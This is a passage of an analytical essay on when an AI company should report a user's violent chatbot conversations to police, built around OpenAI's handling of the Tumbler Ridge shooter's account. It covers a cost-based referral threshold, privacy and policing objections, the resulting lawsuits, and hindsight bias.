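Their case rests on the size of the harm. In the cost rule, M is the harm of a miss and F the harm of a wrongful action. For a referral, the rule needs one more number, e, the chance that the police would prevent the attack if they knew. A referral saves an expected p × e × M and costs an expected (1 − p) × F, so it is worth making when:

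p > F / (F + e × M)

| One missed attack is as bad as | Threshold if the police always succeed | Threshold if they succeed one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wrongful report | 50% | 83% |
| 100 wrongful reports | 1% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 wrongful reports | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Most people would consider a school shooting worse than one wrongful report. If a shooting is as bad as 100 wrongful reports, the company should call the police even when the user is probably harmless. The standard "credible and imminent" sounds much more demanding than a probability threshold of 1% or 5%.

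The last column gives the main reason for caution in this argument. A referral helps only if somebody can act on it, and the police may find no crime to investigate and no grounds to take away a weapon. OpenAI has pointed to other institutions in its court filings. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company as saying that the shooting involves local law enforcement, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. This may be partly a legal tactic, but an attack can still happen after a company passes on a warning.

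### Objections to a lower threshold

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, accepts that a report would have been better than a ban in this case, but he opposes a general duty to report on weaker evidence. He argues that such a duty would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. It would also be hard to confine to chatbots, because technology companies handle text messages, emails and stored documents too, and the same logic would apply to almost everything people write.

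One reply is that the privacy loss had already happened. OpenAI's software had scanned Van Rootselaar's messages and its staff had read them, so a referral would have exposed the messages to one more reader. This is a fair reply about a single account but a weaker defense of a legal duty, because a company that could be liable for missing a threat has a reason to flag more conversations and have more people read them. If the duty applied only to threats that staff had seen, a company might instead review fewer conversations.

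Geist also warns that users could face police investigations "or worse" if the standard is too low. In the Brazilian case, a man whose guilt was still in dispute spent 54 days in custody. Supporters of a lower threshold can answer that F is not fixed. A phone call or a visit from a mental health worker does less harm than an arrest, and sending the police the whole conversation would help them recognise a mistake. But the company doesn't control what the police do once they have a user's name.

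Geist describes the effect on the police as "opening the police-reporting floodgates". At present, four officers could handle OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter if each took ten hours of police work. A legal duty to report violent conversations could require many more officers. American law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. If it reported violent conversations at the same rate, again at ten hours each, they would occupy 875 officers working eight-hour days. Violent intent is also harder to recognise than illegal images, so more of the reports would probably be wrong.

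People may also stop confiding in chatbots. The Florida sheriff, Carmine Marceno, told users that "you are never truly anonymous", and someone with violent thoughts who hears this may keep quiet or move to a service that doesn't monitor conversations. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, makes a similar point about the near-endless choice of chatbots. Suppose 100 people planning violence talk to a chatbot and the company refers 20 of them to the police. If a lower threshold doubles that share to 40% but half of the planners leave, the company still refers 20, along with more harmless users. The planners who leave also no longer see the chatbot's suggestions to seek help.

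No one knows how many people would leave. Many users already disclose plans to a company that has publicly described its referrals, perhaps because they haven't read the policy or because they want someone to notice. More people may leave as arrests become better known.

As a first step, Geist wants companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many reports they make to the police each year. If a government finds the standards too strict, it can then develop uniform ones. Publication would let people outside the companies argue about the threshold before an attack rather than only after one, though it would not by itself have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge.

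### Canadian demands and American lawsuits

Canadian politicians reacted within weeks of the shooting. Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and complained that they had brought no substantial new safety protocols. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would step in if the company did not change. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. O'Leary's letter, sent two days after the Ottawa meeting, offered voluntary commitments instead: direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds for automated detection.

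The question of a legal duty has meanwhile gone to court in California, where OpenAI is based. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that staff and students from the school sued in September, after seven earlier suits by victims' families. Eby said OpenAI had brought on the new suits by walking away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Later that month OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that courts in British Columbia were better placed to judge questions of the province's law. That argument became more awkward in October, when the province itself sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco.

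On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed. She allowed narrow redactions, such as of guidance on making weapons, and put off a decision on the complete logs. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, an American law against disclosing users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. If courts agree in other cases, that law will be less of an obstacle to referrals.

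Four days later OpenAI filed another motion to dismiss, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It contrasted itself with a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The comparison draws on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California case which established that therapists may have to protect someone their patient threatens. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers have only the text. But OpenAI already employs people to assess such risks and calls the police when it considers a risk high enough.

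Another lawsuit may test the comparison more directly. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman identified as Jane Doe says OpenAI flagged her stalker for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. She says a safety team reviewed the account the next day, including conversations that named people he was targeting, and that OpenAI failed to warn any of them. If she is right, the reviewers had the names of possible victims. Public accounts of the June 2025 review do not mention any such names.

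If the courts do find a duty, companies will probably refer people to the police on weaker evidence, because a missed attack could cost them a large settlement, while most people wrongly reported would never sue. Security analysts who feared fines for missing a threat likewise passed too many doubtful cases to their customers.

### Judging one missed case

Warning signs look clearer after an attack than they did before it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it affects almost everyone who has commented on Tumbler Ridge, including OpenAI. Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account, but by then anyone assessing the June messages knew about the attack.

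Judging the decision fairly requires knowing how many users had similar conversations and never attacked anyone. Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 accounts that summer for such conversations, and one of the users later attacked people. Each account would have had a 0.1% chance of belonging to a future attacker, and a rule that caught the attacker would also have sent the police to 999 other users. If there were only ten such accounts, the probability was 10%, and the decision not to call is much harder to defend. OpenAI could count the similar accounts, but the number is not public.

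Geist suggests judging the company by its process and by whether it followed its own standards. That avoids judging it in hindsight, but a company can follow its standards even when they are bad.

The reported debate among employees is better evidence, because at least some trained people thought the risk was high enough to call the police, and said so before anyone knew the outcome. It would still help to know how often the same people had urged a referral for users who then harmed no one. If they urged one every week, their warning in June was less informative than it now appears.

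To test its new criteria without relying on memory, OpenAI could mix the June 2025 conversations, with names and dates removed, into a set of similar accounts whose users never attacked anyone, and give the set to experienced reviewers who don't recognise the case. The share of reviewers who refer the June account would show whether the criteria catch it, and how often they refer the others would show how many harmless people the police would have to visit.
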